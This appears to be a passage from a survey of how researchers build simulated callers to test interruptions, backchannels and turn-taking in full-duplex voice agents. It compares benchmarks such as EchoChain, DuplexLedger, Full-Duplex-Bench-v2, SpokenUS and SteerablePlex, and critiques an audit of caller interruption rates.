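These results show that the planned events nearly always happened, which is an achievement when the agent can say anything. The caller missed at most one window in 140 conversations with GPT Live 1.0, even though that model couldn't use the stopped clock. The results are weaker evidence of precise timing. A tool that runs for 60 seconds gives the caller 300 ticks in which to speak, so an intervention could be many seconds late and still count as a hit. The 700 conversations also include 100 baseline ones in which the caller made its requests but had no intervention to time. The paper doesn't report how soon the caller spoke after hearing the item that was meant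 to prompt its question.

Two agents can also be at different stages of a task when the same trigger fires. Realtime 1.5 calls its tools one after another, while the other four agents run them at the same time. If the caller changes the priorities during the 60-second search, an agent that runs its tools at the same time may already have the other four results while Realtime 1.5 hasn't yet requested some of them.

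Planned interruptions allow comparisons that a caller who interrupts freely couldn't provide. In one version of the same 20 scenarios, the caller asked for a pause during the agent's report, and in the other the caller asked a question. On average, the five agents went back to the unfinished report 74% of the time after a pause and 49% of the time after a question. The agents had the same tools and information in both versions, so the kind of interruption probably explains much of the difference. Timing could also explain some of it, because the two interruptions don't have to come at the same point in the report.

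### A fixed delay

*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler trigger. Its simulator detects when the model starts speaking, waits for a set delay, and plays the interruption. The delay is the same for every model, but the paper doesn't give its length.

A language model writes the user's next message and the interruption before the model under test has replied to either. A synthesizer then generates the audio for both in the same cloned voice. Preparing the audio in advance prevents slow synthesis from delaying the interruption, but the interruption can't respond to anything in the reply. The prompt therefore specifies interruptions that suit the topic and don't depend on the model's exact words, such as a user remembering that their budget has dropped. The conversation adapts only between exchanges, when a planner uses the latest reply to choose what the user brings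 up next.

Models given the same history, recording and timing rule can still face different tasks, depending on what they said in the few seconds before the interruption. In one published conversation, a user in a corner shop has heard two suggestions, barbecue crisps with ginger beer and beef jerky with iced black tea, and asks the model to pick the winner. The user then interrupts to say they can't have caffeine so late in the day. GPT-realtime had just picked the tea, so it had to change its answer. The other three models had picked the ginger beer, which has no caffeine, so they only had to keep their answer, but one of them, Grok Voice Agent, switched to the tea.

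With a fixed delay, the amount the model has said before the interruption also varies. In this example, the transcripts of the interrupted replies range from 18 to 31 words.

*EchoChain* has no automatic check for interruptions that come at the wrong time. Modi and colleagues mention that buffering in some models may cause small deviations, but they don't measure them. When a classifier flags a possible failure, human reviewers read the transcript, listen to the audio, and reject the conversation if the interruption doesn't fit, the user sounds like a tester, or the audio is poor. Reviewers would probably miss an interruption that came 300 ms late but still made sense.

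Because the content was fixed, Modi and colleagues could also deliver it after the model had finished its reply, to measure the effect of the interruption itself. In a sample of 48 conversations covering all four models, failures fell from 92 to 55, a drop of 40%. This may overstate the effect, because a conversation enters the benchmark only after one of the models appears to have failed its interrupted version. Language models' responses vary from run to run, so a second attempt would probably have gone better on average even with the interruption.

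### Fixing the whole script

*DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing memory in which the user's entire side of the conversation is fixed except for its timing. Each of its 1,094 sessions, in Chinese or English, has a set order of events and ends with spoken questions about what the user said. The simulator plays an interruption once the model has spoken continuously for 500 ms, and a backchannel after 800 ms. It detects speech from the sound in the model's audio stream, because the stream may contain only silence.

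When the user interrupts half a second into the reply, the restaurant's agent has had time to say little more than "I'm sorry". In most cases the user is correcting something they said themselves, such as a date or an address, which makes sense whatever the agent has begun to say. The interruption isn't meant as an objection to the reply, since the user has hardly heard any of it.

If the model doesn't start speaking within ten seconds, the simulator skips the event and records it as unrealized. Li and colleagues calculate the share of planned events that were realized in each session, then average it over the sessions. This realized rate was 44.63% for Moshi and 93.54% for PersonaPlex, with the other three models in between. PersonaPlex was exposed to the most events but was also the slowest to stop when interrupted, so a high rate isn't a sign of skill.

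Skipped events can also lower the memory scores. Suppose a user asks for Friday and is scheduled to interrupt later and change it to Saturday. If the model stays silent, the simulator never plays the correction, but "Saturday" is still the expected answer to the question at the end. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their memory scores mix missed information with forgotten information. Moshi gave the corrected value in only 2.19% of cases, and some of its failures may involve corrections it never heard.

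APEX-Voice, a benchmark by Mathur and Manocha, tests agents on professional work, including corrections and changes in what they are authorized to do. According to *Joi-Bench-Task*, the simulated user in APEX-Voice chooses among prerecorded utterances based on the state of the workflow.

*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the agent's side of the conversation as well. Language models write a complete service call, choose the exact point where the user cuts in, and write an interruption that responds only to the words spoken up to that point. The interruptions include corrections, complaints, changes of topic and murmurs. The model under test receives the conversation up to the interruption and replies, and a language model grades the reply. Because the same process writes both sides, the interruption can fit the agent's words closely, even mid-sentence. Tang and colleagues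 contrast this with *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, whose examiner cuts in at pauses found by a voice activity detector.

*IHBench* doesn't adapt to the model under test, and the model doesn't have to notice the interruption or stop talking. This matters most for murmurs. After an "mm-hm", the model should continue its interrupted sentence exactly where it stopped, and OpenAI's audio models did so in only 7 to 31% of cases. In a live call, a model that ignored the murmur would have kept talking. The results therefore show that the models are bad at resuming a sentence that the test has cut off, but not whether they stop too easily.

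### Interruptions without a reason

How hard interruptions are to plan depends on what prompts them. People can remember a dietary restriction or notice a low battery at any time, so a timer or a tool event is enough to place the interruption. A caller who objects to the patio being full has to wait until the agent says it is. Only a simulator that follows the agent's words can place that objection properly, and some agents will never say the patio is full.

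Even a simulated caller with a good reason to interrupt may do so at an odd moment. Modi and colleagues accept that some of their interruption points are less natural than others because no person judges the timing. Their simulator also interrupts in every exchange after the first, which few real callers would do. An agent's failure rate in such a test is therefore a poor guide to how often it would fail with ordinary customers.

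The trade-off is usually worthwhile for studying what an agent does after an interruption. A simulated caller that chooses when to interrupt might need hundreds of calls to produce 20 requests for a pause in the middle of a report, and no two would come in the same circumstances. Planned interruptions are less suitable for testing whether an agent can tell a serious objection from a pointless remark, because the simulator's own objections may be pointless.

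A tester also has to decide what the simulator should do when the right moment doesn't come. If it plays the cue anyway, as in *DuplexAct*, every model gets the interruption, but some interruptions make no sense. If it skips the cue, as in *DuplexLedger*, it avoids interrupting a silent model, but quiet models then face fewer interruptions than talkative ones, which makes their scores harder to compare. Reporting the number of forced or skipped cues for each model would at least show how large the problem is.

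## Using speech models as the simulated user

Planned triggers work only for interruptions that the tester has anticipated. To make the caller more spontaneous, the tester can have a speech model play the whole role, as OpenAI does with its GPT-Live caller. A speech model takes in the agent's intonation, which a text model never receives, and it doesn't need a separate speech recognizer and synthesizer.

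The tester gives up some control in return. The speech model may start talking at the wrong moment, stray from its assigned request, or begin to act like the agent.

### The examiner's two paces

In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, Lin and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-Realtime as the simulated user, called the Examiner. Its prompt contains a role and a series of goals. In one scenario, it plays a diner who asks to book dinner for tonight or tomorrow, gives the party size and asks for a window seat, leaves a name and number, and then asks the restaurant to confirm everything. The Examiner should repeat or rephrase each request until the agent has dealt with it, and only then move on to the next goal. It ends with a fixed closing line that marks where the scoring software should stop.

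The slow Examiner waits for the agent to finish or pause, while the fast one may also speak over the agent, either to move on to the next goal or to murmur approval. Suppose the agent says, "A window table for four, that's fine. There's parking behind the building if you need it." A fast Examiner could give its name right after "fine", while a slow one would wait until the agent had finished talking about the parking.

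Lin and colleagues publish the settings for both paces, and only one of them differs:

| Setting | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `server_vad` | `server_vad` |
| `create_response` | true | true |
| `interrupt_response` | false | true |

According to OpenAI's reference documentation, `interrupt_response` controls whether GPT-Realtime cancels its own reply when the other party starts speaking. If the agent murmurs "mm-hmm" while the Examiner is reading out a phone number, the fast Examiner stops and the slow one carries on. The setting makes the fast Examiner easier to interrupt but has no direct effect on how often it interrupts the agent, although the name suggests permission to do so.

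The `create_response` setting makes the Examiner start speaking. When it is on, GPT-Realtime replies once a voice activity detector registers the end of the agent's speech, by default after 500 ms of silence. With these settings alone, neither Examiner can start while the agent is in the middle of a fluent sentence. Telling GPT-Realtime in the prompt to interrupt wouldn't help, because it produces no reply until something triggers one. In the example, if the agent paused for half a second after "fine", both Examiners would start talking there. Otherwise, both would hear about the parking.

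The published settings explain how the two Examiners yield, but not how the fast one interrupts. Lin and colleagues list completed goals and backchannel cues among the triggers for its interruptions, so their software may request those replies separately. If it doesn't, the fast Examiner can interrupt only by wrongly treating a pause as the end of a turn, which the slow one would also do. How the fast Examiner interrupts matters because the models under test scored differently at the two paces.

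Even the difference in yielding is uncertain. In the forum post *Issues with realtime turn-taking*, a developer reports that the model still stopped when someone talked over it, even with `interrupt_response` turned off. The same thing may not have happened in the benchmark, but a tester could easily check the recordings.

The slow setting may also cause some long silences. OpenAI warns that with `interrupt_response` off, GPT-Realtime may fail to create a reply if it is already speaking. If the agent answers a little early, the detector can register the end of the answer while the slow Examiner is still finishing its question. The Examiner may then never reply, leaving each waiting for the other to speak.

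OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes another detector, which estimates from the speaker's words whether they have finished and waits longer after an "ummm". Its `eagerness` setting caps the wait at 8, 4 or 2 seconds, so a tester could use it to make a caller more or less patient. The caller still couldn't start speaking before the agent stops.

OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-Realtime on January 20, 2027. Lin and colleagues' software can use other speech models as the Examiner, but a replacement will behave differently, so new scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones.

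### Completing the goals in order

A simulated user with good timing is of little use if it skips part of the test. *SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different speech models play the Examiner in the 200 scenarios of *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*. The agent was always PersonaPlex, an open full-duplex model that takes its role and voice from a prompt. Each call ended after two minutes, and a language model judged from the transcript whether the Examiner had completed its four goals in the right order.

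GPT-Realtime followed most individual instructions but often failed to complete the whole sequence in order. If the simulated diner never asks for a confirmation, the test can't show whether the agent would have confirmed the right details. If the diner gives a phone number before saying what it is for, the agent faces a more confusing call than other agents did.

PersonaPlex may have caused some of these failures. When it played the Examiner, it scored highest for naturalness and lowest for completing goals, so it may also distract the model it talks to. GPT-Realtime would probably keep to its script better with an agent that tried to take the booking.

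### Callers that offer to help

Developers train most speech models to be assistants. When a tester tells one to play a customer, it may start offering help instead of asking for it, a failure called role inversion or role drift.

In one example from *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) told PersonaPlex to play Rachel Littlewood, who needs a hotel in the west of the city for seven people for four nights from Tuesday, and then a museum. PersonaPlex introduced itself as Rachel and asked how it could assist with the hotel booking. It later said it was staying in Los Angeles, asked the agent how many people were in the group, and offered to check the area.

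PersonaPlex conveyed every required detail in only 6 of 100 such calls, a goal coverage of 0.06. It conveyed about half of the individual details, so it partly followed its instructions. But an agent can't book a hotel for a customer who doesn't say how many people are coming, and a test that counted completed bookings would record the simulated user's omission as the agent's failure.

The other models in the comparison were not full-duplex, and their goal coverage varied widely:

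| Simulated user | Goal coverage |
|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.06 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni-4B | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.80 |
| SpokenUS | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 0.93 |

Lee and colleagues also saw role inversion in GLM-4-Voice and InteractiveOmni, and think heavy training as assistants is the likely cause. They conclude that prompted speech models can't serve as faithful simulated users. That seems too strong, since Qwen3-Omni reached 0.93 with only a prompt, and Lin and colleagues chose GPT-Realtime partly because it rarely confuses its role. Role inversion may be mostly a problem of small models, but it could persist in full-duplex models because they have to produce audio continuously with little delay, which Zheng and colleagues say limits their size.

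In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) let three open full-duplex models talk to each other and to copies of themselves. Each model had a private role, such as doctor or patient, and each conversation lasted a minute. The software advanced both models in steps of 80 ms, and each model heard what the other had produced one step earlier.

A language model then judged how often each model kept to its role:

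| Model | With a partner that engages | With a partner that digresses |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.68 | 0.83 |

PersonaPlex does much better here than in the hotel calls, probably because acting like a patient is easier than conveying every detail of a booking. Its main problem was that it opened with small talk and took 25 to 27 seconds to enter its role when talking with the other two models. Once in the role it rarely left, so the slow start mattered less in longer calls. Raon entered its role within about 11 seconds but drifted out of it in more than half of its conversations with a copy of itself, and longer calls gave it more time to drift.

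How often a model produced backchannels also depended on its partner. PersonaPlex produced far more with Raon than with the other models, and MiniCPM-o produced almost none when it talked to a copy of itself. A tester who uses one of these models as the simulated user can't assume that every agent will get the same number of backchannels.

### A caller trained to interrupt

Lee and colleagues trained a model specifically to play the customer. SpokenUS starts from a small text model, Qwen2.5-3B, and works in three modes:

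1. In *listening mode*, it receives the agent's speech as a stream of audio tokens, 25 per second. After each token, a part of the model called the turn-taking head estimates the probabilities of three classes: "listen", "barge-in" and "turn-end".
2. In *pre-scripting mode*, which begins after a barge-in or turn-end prediction, it writes what the caller will say, including an emotion and hesitations such as "uh".
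3. In *speaking mode*, it turns the script into speech.

To avoid reacting to a single misleading token, SpokenUS combines the probabilities for the last six tokens and gives newer ones more weight. The score for a class *c* is

*s*<sub>c</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>c,k</sub>

where *k* runs from 1 for the oldest token to 6 for the newest. The weights rise in equal steps. If they add up to 1, as the thresholds suggest, then *w*<sub>k</sub> = *k*/21, and the newest token counts for 29% of the score. The caller speaks when the barge-in score exceeds 0.05 or the turn-end score exceeds 0.45.

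A barge-in probability of 18% on the newest token is enough to trigger an interruption, even if the other five tokens are at zero. To trigger an ordinary reply in the same way, the two newest tokens would both need a turn-end probability of about 86%. Lee and colleagues set the barge-in threshold low because interruptions are rare in the training data and the head therefore gives them low probabilities.

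They trained the head by labelling the last six tokens (240 ms) of each agent turn as "turn-end" or "barge-in", and everything before them as "listen". They describe 240 ms as the average human reaction time when taking a turn, but they cite Stivers and colleagues, who measured gaps between turns, not reaction times. The six-token window may still work well, but it is less than half of the about 550 ms that Levinson and Torreira think people need to react to silence.

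### How often it picks the right moment

Lee and colleagues tested the head on 500 agent turns that ended normally and 500 that ended with an interruption:

| What the head did | Normal endings | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: chose the right class within the last 240 ms | 66.0% | 58.6% |
| Early: triggered before the last 240 ms | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| Confused: triggered in time but chose the other speaking class | 16.4% | 11.0% |
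| Missed: never triggered | 7.2% | 12.4% |

Confusion hardly affects the timing, since the caller starts speaking in either case. If confused predictions count as successes, the head timed 82.4% of turn ends and 69.6% of barge-ins correctly.

The early predictions are more harmful. If errors are independent, a 10.4% chance of starting early in each ordinary agent turn gives a 67% chance of at least one unplanned interruption in a ten-turn call. An early barge-in can also make no sense, because the caller may try to correct a mistake the agent hasn't made yet. When the caller was supposed to correct a mistake, the head triggered early 21.8% of the time.

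In a simpler method, the simulated user speaks as soon as "listen" is no longer the most probable class. This method correctly identified 79.8% of turn ends but only 39.8% of barge-ins. A tester who mainly wants prompt replies might prefer it.

All of these figures come from prepared agent speech that stops where the caller should speak, whereas a live agent would still be talking when the caller interrupted. A synthesizer may pronounce the last word of a cut-off sentence differently from the same word in a complete sentence, so the head may have learned to recognize the cut as well as the reason for interrupting. If so, it would do worse with a live agent.

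SpokenUS also isn't fully duplex. Its modes run one after another, so it can start speaking over the agent but doesn't listen while it speaks. If the agent ignored an interruption, SpokenUS couldn't detect this until it had finished speaking. Lee and colleagues list overlapping speech among the behaviours they haven't yet modelled.

### Interruptions written by a language model

A language model inserted the 79,141 barge-ins in the training data for SpokenUS. Lee and colleagues started mostly from written customer-service dialogues and randomly selected a quarter of the exchanges. They used Qwen3-32B to decide whether an interruption would fit and, if so, to cut off the agent's sentence and write the caller's words and the agent's recovery. A speech synthesizer then produced the audio.

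The caller interrupts to correct an error, ask about something unclear, or move on after hearing enough. The agents in the original dialogues hadn't made errors for the caller to correct, so Qwen3-32B generated some. In one example, the agent begins to confirm a table "for two peo" and the caller interrupts to say that it should be three.

Three people rated 20 of the barge-ins on whether the agent's words gave the caller a reason to interrupt, for example by naming a restaurant in the wrong part of town. Of their 60 ratings, 83% were favourable. This is modest evidence that the interruptions make sense, but it doesn't show that a person would have interrupted at the same word, or at all.

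Some of the interruptions are closer to backchannels. In one prompt example, the agent is saying which flight it will book when the caller says "Uh-huh", and the agent stops mid-sentence. A real agent should keep talking, as most people would. Training on such examples could teach SpokenUS that a backchannel ends the agent's turn.

Lee and colleagues also included human recordings from SpokenWOZ, a collection of spoken customer-service dialogues, but these contain no barge-ins, so SpokenUS didn't learn its interruption timing from people. The head also couldn't learn from them how long people wait before replying, because its labels mark the end of every agent turn in the same way. SpokenUS can still sound lifelike, and listeners rated it above the human recordings, which have telephone-quality sound.

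It is unclear whether other researchers can use SpokenUS. Lee and colleagues say they are releasing it and link to their code. *Prompts versus Rules*, published in October 2026, reports that the training data are public but the model's weights and the software for running it are not, so it couldn't test SpokenUS in live calls.

### Learning timing from both sides of a conversation

A speech model could learn human timing from recordings of real conversations with each speaker on a separate channel. Given both channels up to some moment, the model learns to predict what comes next. Every gap, murmur and interruption then serves as a training example without anyone having to label it.

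Voice activity projection applies this idea to timing alone. In its usual form, the model predicts which of the two people will be speaking during the next two seconds. It divides that time into four intervals, of 200, 400, 600 and 800 ms, and predicts for each person whether each interval will contain mostly speech or mostly silence. These eight yes-or-no values have 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible patterns, and the model assigns a probability to each.

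A simulated caller could use these probabilities to speak before the agent has gone silent. If the model expects the agent to stop within 200 ms and the caller to start, the caller can begin a prepared reply. If the model expects a short burst from the caller while the agent continues, the caller can murmur. The caller could then respond differently to the restaurant agent's "We have a table inside" depending on whether the agent's voice falls or stays level.

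Voice activity projection alone would not be enough to simulate objections, because it predicts what people usually do at such a moment without accounting for the fact that this caller wanted the patio. A language model could decide whether the caller has something to say, and voice activity projection could determine when to say it.

The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) cites work on real-time and multilingual versions of voice activity projection, so speed and language needn't prevent simulators from using it. But none of the simulators described above uses it to decide when the caller speaks. They use rules, prompts, planned triggers, a general speech model or, in the case of SpokenUS, a specially trained turn-taking head.

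### Asking for a number of interruptions

Full-duplex speech models can learn timing and words together. They produce audio for every short slice of time, which is mostly silence while the other party is talking. They don't need a separate step to decide when to speak, but a tester needs some way to influence them.

In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) present a model whose prompt specifies a voice, a topic, who speaks first, and exact numbers of backchannels and interruptions. They suggest that a tester could use it to see how another model handles, say, five interruptions and four backchannels. Their model is small enough to train in two days on four graphics processors.

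The numbers in the prompt have only a weak to moderate influence on the model's behaviour. *Prompts versus Rules* gives correlations of 0.25 to 0.54 between the behaviour requested and the behaviour produced. Squaring these shows that the request accounts for about 6 to 29% of the variation in the result. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove the counts were right, since a model that always interrupted half as often as requested would also have a correlation of 1.

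Counting errors may explain some of the mismatch, since they would weaken the correlation even if the model followed the prompt exactly. Züfle and colleagues found that their first detection software often misclassified interruptions and backchannels, so they compared several methods and used the most reliable one.

F-Actor's timing isn't human either, because its two-channel training data, about 2,000 hours, are synthetic. Züfle and colleagues would have preferred real conversations, but they say no large, high-quality collection has interruptions and backchannels labelled. They tested F-Actor by having two copies talk to each other, so the results don't show how it would behave with an unfamiliar agent.

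Synthetic dialogues can contain far more interruptions and backchannels than human ones. *Enabling Conversational Behavior Reasoning Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech* (2025) compared its generated dialogues with human conversations of the same kind. Interruptions made up 17.6% of events in the generated dialogues and 0.40% in the human ones, while backchannels made up 6.4% and 0.30%. F-Actor and SpokenUS use different datasets, but the comparison shows how far off these rates can be when a language model writes both sides. A model trained on such dialogues would interrupt far too often.

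### Training with human telephone calls

Zheng and colleagues come closest to a simulated user whose timing is learned from human conversation. Their model, SteerablePlex, is PersonaPlex trained further, partly on Fisher, a collection of recorded telephone calls. It controls its own timing, while a separate language model, called the director, keeps it on script.

Every two seconds, the director checks the caller's progress and can send a short instruction such as "Ask for a latte." The software pauses the conversation's clock while it inserts the instruction into the text that SteerablePlex produces alongside its speech. Unlike the two-second checks in *τ-Voice*, the director's checks affect only what the caller should bring up next, so the caller can start speaking between them.

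In training, SteerablePlex heard 30 seconds of a recorded call, received an instruction and produced the next 20 seconds. It did this eight times for each example, and the training favoured the better attempts. Two of the six rewards were for following the instruction and for speaking naturally in the right role. The other four concerned timing:

- *Overlap.* The model loses points when more than 10% of its speech overlaps with its partner's.
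- *Pauses.* It loses points for starting a longer utterance in a pause after which the partner continued in the reference.
- *Delay.* It loses points for each moment it waits, up to five seconds, when the reference speaker took the turn.
- *Backchannels.* It gains points for murmuring within one second of where the reference speaker did.

The overlap limit is close to human behaviour. In Switchboard, both people spoke at once 3.8% of the time, which is roughly 8% of each person's speech if each spoke about half the time. The backchannel reward is looser, because a backchannel that comes a second late can fall in the middle of the partner's next sentence.

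Zheng and colleagues rewarded the model for its timing as well as for completing its goals, because a model rewarded only for completing its goals can succeed by talking over its partner until it has mentioned everything. They scored each timing behaviour separately before combining the scores, so the one that varied most wouldn't dominate.

SteerablePlex improved on PersonaPlex but still has trouble with pauses. On the real conversations in the first *Full-Duplex-Bench*, PersonaPlex took the turn during 72% of the speaker's pauses and SteerablePlex during 50%. As a simulated caller, SteerablePlex could therefore often cut in when an agent pauses before it has finished speaking. It also murmured less than PersonaPlex.

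A second version had extra training on synthetic dialogues based on the *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* scenarios. It completed more goals than GPT-Realtime and more often completed them in the right order, including in 20 scenarios that Zheng and colleagues had kept out of its training. The version without this training completed many goals but rarely completed the whole sequence in order.

Even the training on human calls shared a limitation with replay tests. The partner's side was recorded, so the partner never stopped, objected or changed the subject when SteerablePlex interrupted. SteerablePlex could learn when the person in the recording spoke, but not how a partner would respond to its interruptions. In the live calls that followed, its only partner was PersonaPlex, and Zheng and colleagues scored the caller rather than the agent.

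## Whether simulated timing matches its settings and human speech

Zheng and colleagues scored their simulated caller's timing as well as its words. Most developers of simulated users publish the caller's settings and then measure only the agent. Testers who rely on such a caller need to know both whether it behaved as configured and whether it behaved like a person, because a caller could interrupt every sentence exactly as its settings require and still be unlike any real customer.

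A simulated caller can depart from its settings by interrupting accidentally. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), a test program played one side of a negotiation and spoke its next line after two seconds of silence. The two voices overlapped once in 77 calls with an agent built on the Pipecat framework and 26 times in 77 calls with GPT-Live. In 22 of those 26 overlaps, GPT-Live had paused partway through its answer and resumed just as the program began to speak. The program followed the same rule in every call, so how often it accidentally interrupted depended on how long the agent paused.

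### Counting what the caller did

Dialpad's audit in *Prompts versus Rules* is the most detailed attempt to count what simulated users do. Dialpad ran the retail tasks in *τ-Voice*, sampled 20 successful calls and counted the simulated caller's interruptions and murmurs from the tick-by-tick logs. The caller interrupted 219 times over 346 agent turns, or 0.633 times per turn, and murmured 13 times in 1,277 checks.

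Each check represents about two seconds of agent speech, so the agents talked for roughly 43 minutes in total. The caller therefore interrupted about once every 12 seconds of agent speech and murmured about once every three minutes.

Dialpad concludes that the caller is highly aggressive and that prompting a language model is an unreliable way to control this behaviour. However, the caller may not have departed from its settings, since *τ-Voice* has no setting for the number of interruptions. *τ-Voice* mainly prompts the model to judge whether the caller has heard enough to respond, and a model that repeatedly answers yes may be following the prompt correctly.

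The prompt sets a target of one murmur per four to six sentences of extended speech. At three words a second and 11 words a sentence, 43 minutes of speech contains about 700 sentences. If the target covered all of it, the caller should have produced 115 to 175 murmurs, but it produced 13. The prompt's other conditions are hard to meet in a service call, so much of the shortfall could come from the prompt rather than the model's failure to follow it.

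### Why the rule-based rates rise unevenly

Dialpad tested its own rule-based caller in seven conditions of 20 calls each. One was a baseline with neither behaviour, and the others varied either β, the tendency to interrupt, or γ, the tendency to backchannel:

| Setting | Actions | Per call | Share of opportunities | Agent turns | Per agent turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 36 interruptions | 1.80 | 14.8% | 153 | 0.235 |
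| β = 0.7 | 44 interruptions | 2.20 | 17.9% | 153 | 0.288 |
| β = 1.0 | 57 interruptions | 2.85 | 29.4% | 106 | 0.538 |
| γ = 0.3 | 78 murmurs | 3.90 | 41.5% | 143 | 0.545 |
| γ = 0.7 | 94 murmurs | 4.70 | 43.9% | 154 | 0.610 |
| γ = 1.0 | 103 murmurs | 5.15 | 55.1% | 122 | 0.844 |

Every rate rises with its setting, but by uneven amounts. Dialpad says this is because β changes how early in a turn the caller may interrupt and doesn't multiply the number of interruptions. At 0.3, the caller took the first available pause in 13.9% of its interruptions and mostly came in at the third or fourth pause. At 1.0, it took the first pause in 56.1% of them. Since the caller can interrupt each turn only once, raising β often moves an interruption earlier without adding a new one. It adds one only when the turn would otherwise have ended before the caller interrupted.

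This doesn't fully explain the jump between β = 0.7 and β = 1.0, where the rate per turn nearly doubles. Interruptions rose by only 13, while agent turns fell from 153 to 106. If there had still been 153 turns, the rate at β = 1.0 would have been 0.373, so about two-thirds of the jump comes from the smaller number of turns.

Opportunities also fell, from 246 to 194. Dialpad attributes this to interruptions that cut turns short and so remove later pauses, though it considers the effect weak. The effect seems even weaker than that, since the agent made 1.83 usable pauses per turn at β = 1.0 and 1.61 at 0.7. Opportunities fell because there were fewer turns, not because each turn had fewer pauses. With 20 calls per setting, the drop in turns could be due to chance, or an impatient caller could be shortening the calls.

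Murmurs jump from none to more than one every two turns at the lowest setting tested above zero, because the first murmur in a turn is equally likely at any such setting and γ affects only the later ones. A tester therefore can't lower γ to get a caller that murmurs once or twice a call. Even at the high setting of γ = 1.0, the caller never murmured in five of the 20 scenarios.

Dialpad compared each setting with zero and found a clear difference every time, but it didn't test whether neighbouring settings differ. The intervals for extra interruptions per call overlap widely, at 1.40 to 3.05 for β = 0.7 and 1.85 to 3.85 for β = 1.0. The way the rules work makes it plausible that a higher β produces more interruptions, but these calls are weak evidence for the size of each increase.

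The settings aren't rates, so a tester can check only whether a higher setting produced more interruptions. The planned interventions in *Joi-Bench-Task* are easier to check because each one either happened or didn't.

### Three denominators, three impressions

How aggressive the *τ-Voice* caller looks beside the rule-based one depends on the unit of comparison:

- *Per opportunity*, it interrupted 17.1% of the time, slightly less than the rule-based caller at β = 0.7.
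- *Per agent turn*, it interrupted 0.633 times, somewhat more than the rule-based caller at β = 1.0.
- *Per call*, it interrupted 11 times, almost four times as often as the rule-based caller at β = 1.0.

The first comparison means little because an opportunity to interrupt is different for each caller. For the rule-based caller, it is a 200 ms pause in the agent's speech. For the other caller, it is any scheduled check, whether or not the agent has paused. If Sierra halved the interval between checks and the caller still interrupted 219 times, the rate per opportunity would halve even though the calls would sound the same.

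Rates per turn don't account for how long each turn is. A long explanation has many places to interrupt, but it counts as one turn, just as "Which evening?" does. Rates per call depend on call length, and the *τ-Voice* calls averaged 17 agent turns while Dialpad's averaged between five and eight.

Interruptions per minute of agent speech would be a better measure, since it doesn't depend on how often the simulator checks or how the tester divides speech into turns. The estimate for *τ-Voice*, one interruption every 12 seconds, is such a rate. *Prompts versus Rules* doesn't report how long the agent spoke in total in its calls, so there is no matching figure for the rules.

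### What the audit can support

The two callers also spoke to different agents about different tasks. The rule-based caller phoned a commercial agent, while the other spoke to the benchmark's retail agent, which had to identify the customer and confirm each change. An agent that asks many questions gives either caller more chances to answer early.

Dialpad also tested its own rules at three levels for each behaviour, but tested *τ-Voice* only at its default settings. The results therefore can't show that a prompted caller is hard to control. Testing that would have required changing the prompt or the time between checks and seeing whether the interruptions changed to match.

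Sampling only successful calls could bias the rates in either direction. The sample understates interruption if heavy interruption made some calls fail, but overstates it if agents fell silent in the failed calls and callers interrupted them less. The paper, written entirely by Dialpad employees, also compares the company's own method with a rival's.

These problems affect the comparison between the two methods much more than they affect the counts. A caller that interrupts 17 times for every murmur is clearly unbalanced, and a different agent or sample would be unlikely to reverse that.

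A more serious difficulty is that Dialpad describes the caller as cutting agents off in mid-sentence, but its count of interruptions includes early answers to questions. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measures how often agents interrupt users, does not count speech that starts in the last half second of the other person's speech, because that may be an ordinary change of turn. In the jigsaw call, this rule would remove three or four of the seven interruptions that followed the two-second schedule, including "Jigsaw first". If the 20 audited calls were similar, the number of real cut-offs would be well below 219.

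### Where the "um" falls

The audit also tested hesitations, which can be studied without a live conversation. At 299 points in recorded calls where the caller was about to speak, Dialpad had three language models write the caller's next line, with and without instructions to hesitate. It compared these lines with the output of a program that randomly inserts "um", "uh" and repeated words into a finished line.

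Given the same instruction to include hesitations in most sentences, gpt-4o-mini put at least one in 29% of its turns, gpt-5 in 81% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 94%. Changing the model that plays the caller may therefore change how often the caller hesitates, even if the prompt stays the same.

Prompted fillers also clustered on the first word of the turn. Across the three strengths of instruction, 63 to 67% of gpt-4o-mini's fillers and 53 to 60% of Gemini's fell there, compared with 18 to 38% for gpt-5 and 11 to 16% for the insertion program. The hesitation prompt from *τ-Voice* produced only about 12 or 13 fillers per 1,000 words with each model. That prompt also contains a contradictory instruction to avoid filler words, but deleting it made little difference.

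The position of fillers matters for a full-duplex test. When a caller says "a table for, um, Friday", the agent might start talking during the hesitation. In "um, a table for Friday", the filler comes first and the rest is fluent. A caller with nearly all its fillers at the start therefore gives the agent fewer chances to interrupt mid-sentence.

Random insertion isn't necessarily closer to human speech. People often hesitate at the start of a sentence, and Dialpad had no human recordings to show how often. Its program can also put an "um" where few people would, such as between a verb and its object. None of the three models was GPT-4.1, which writes the caller's lines in *τ-Voice*, so the test doesn't show how often that caller hesitates.

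### Which people to compare with

Dialpad acknowledges that it didn't compare any of its rates with human conversation. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which conversations are used.

*HiPLEX* (2026) measured two collections of human conversation in the same way and found that their timing differed enough that a simulated user matching one would not match the other. In Fisher, the telephone calls that Zheng and colleagues used for training, the median floor-transfer offset was essentially zero, and slightly more than half of the turn changes overlapped. In Seamless, a newer collection of improvised and natural conversations, the median was a gap of a third to two-thirds of a second, and about a third of the turn changes overlapped.

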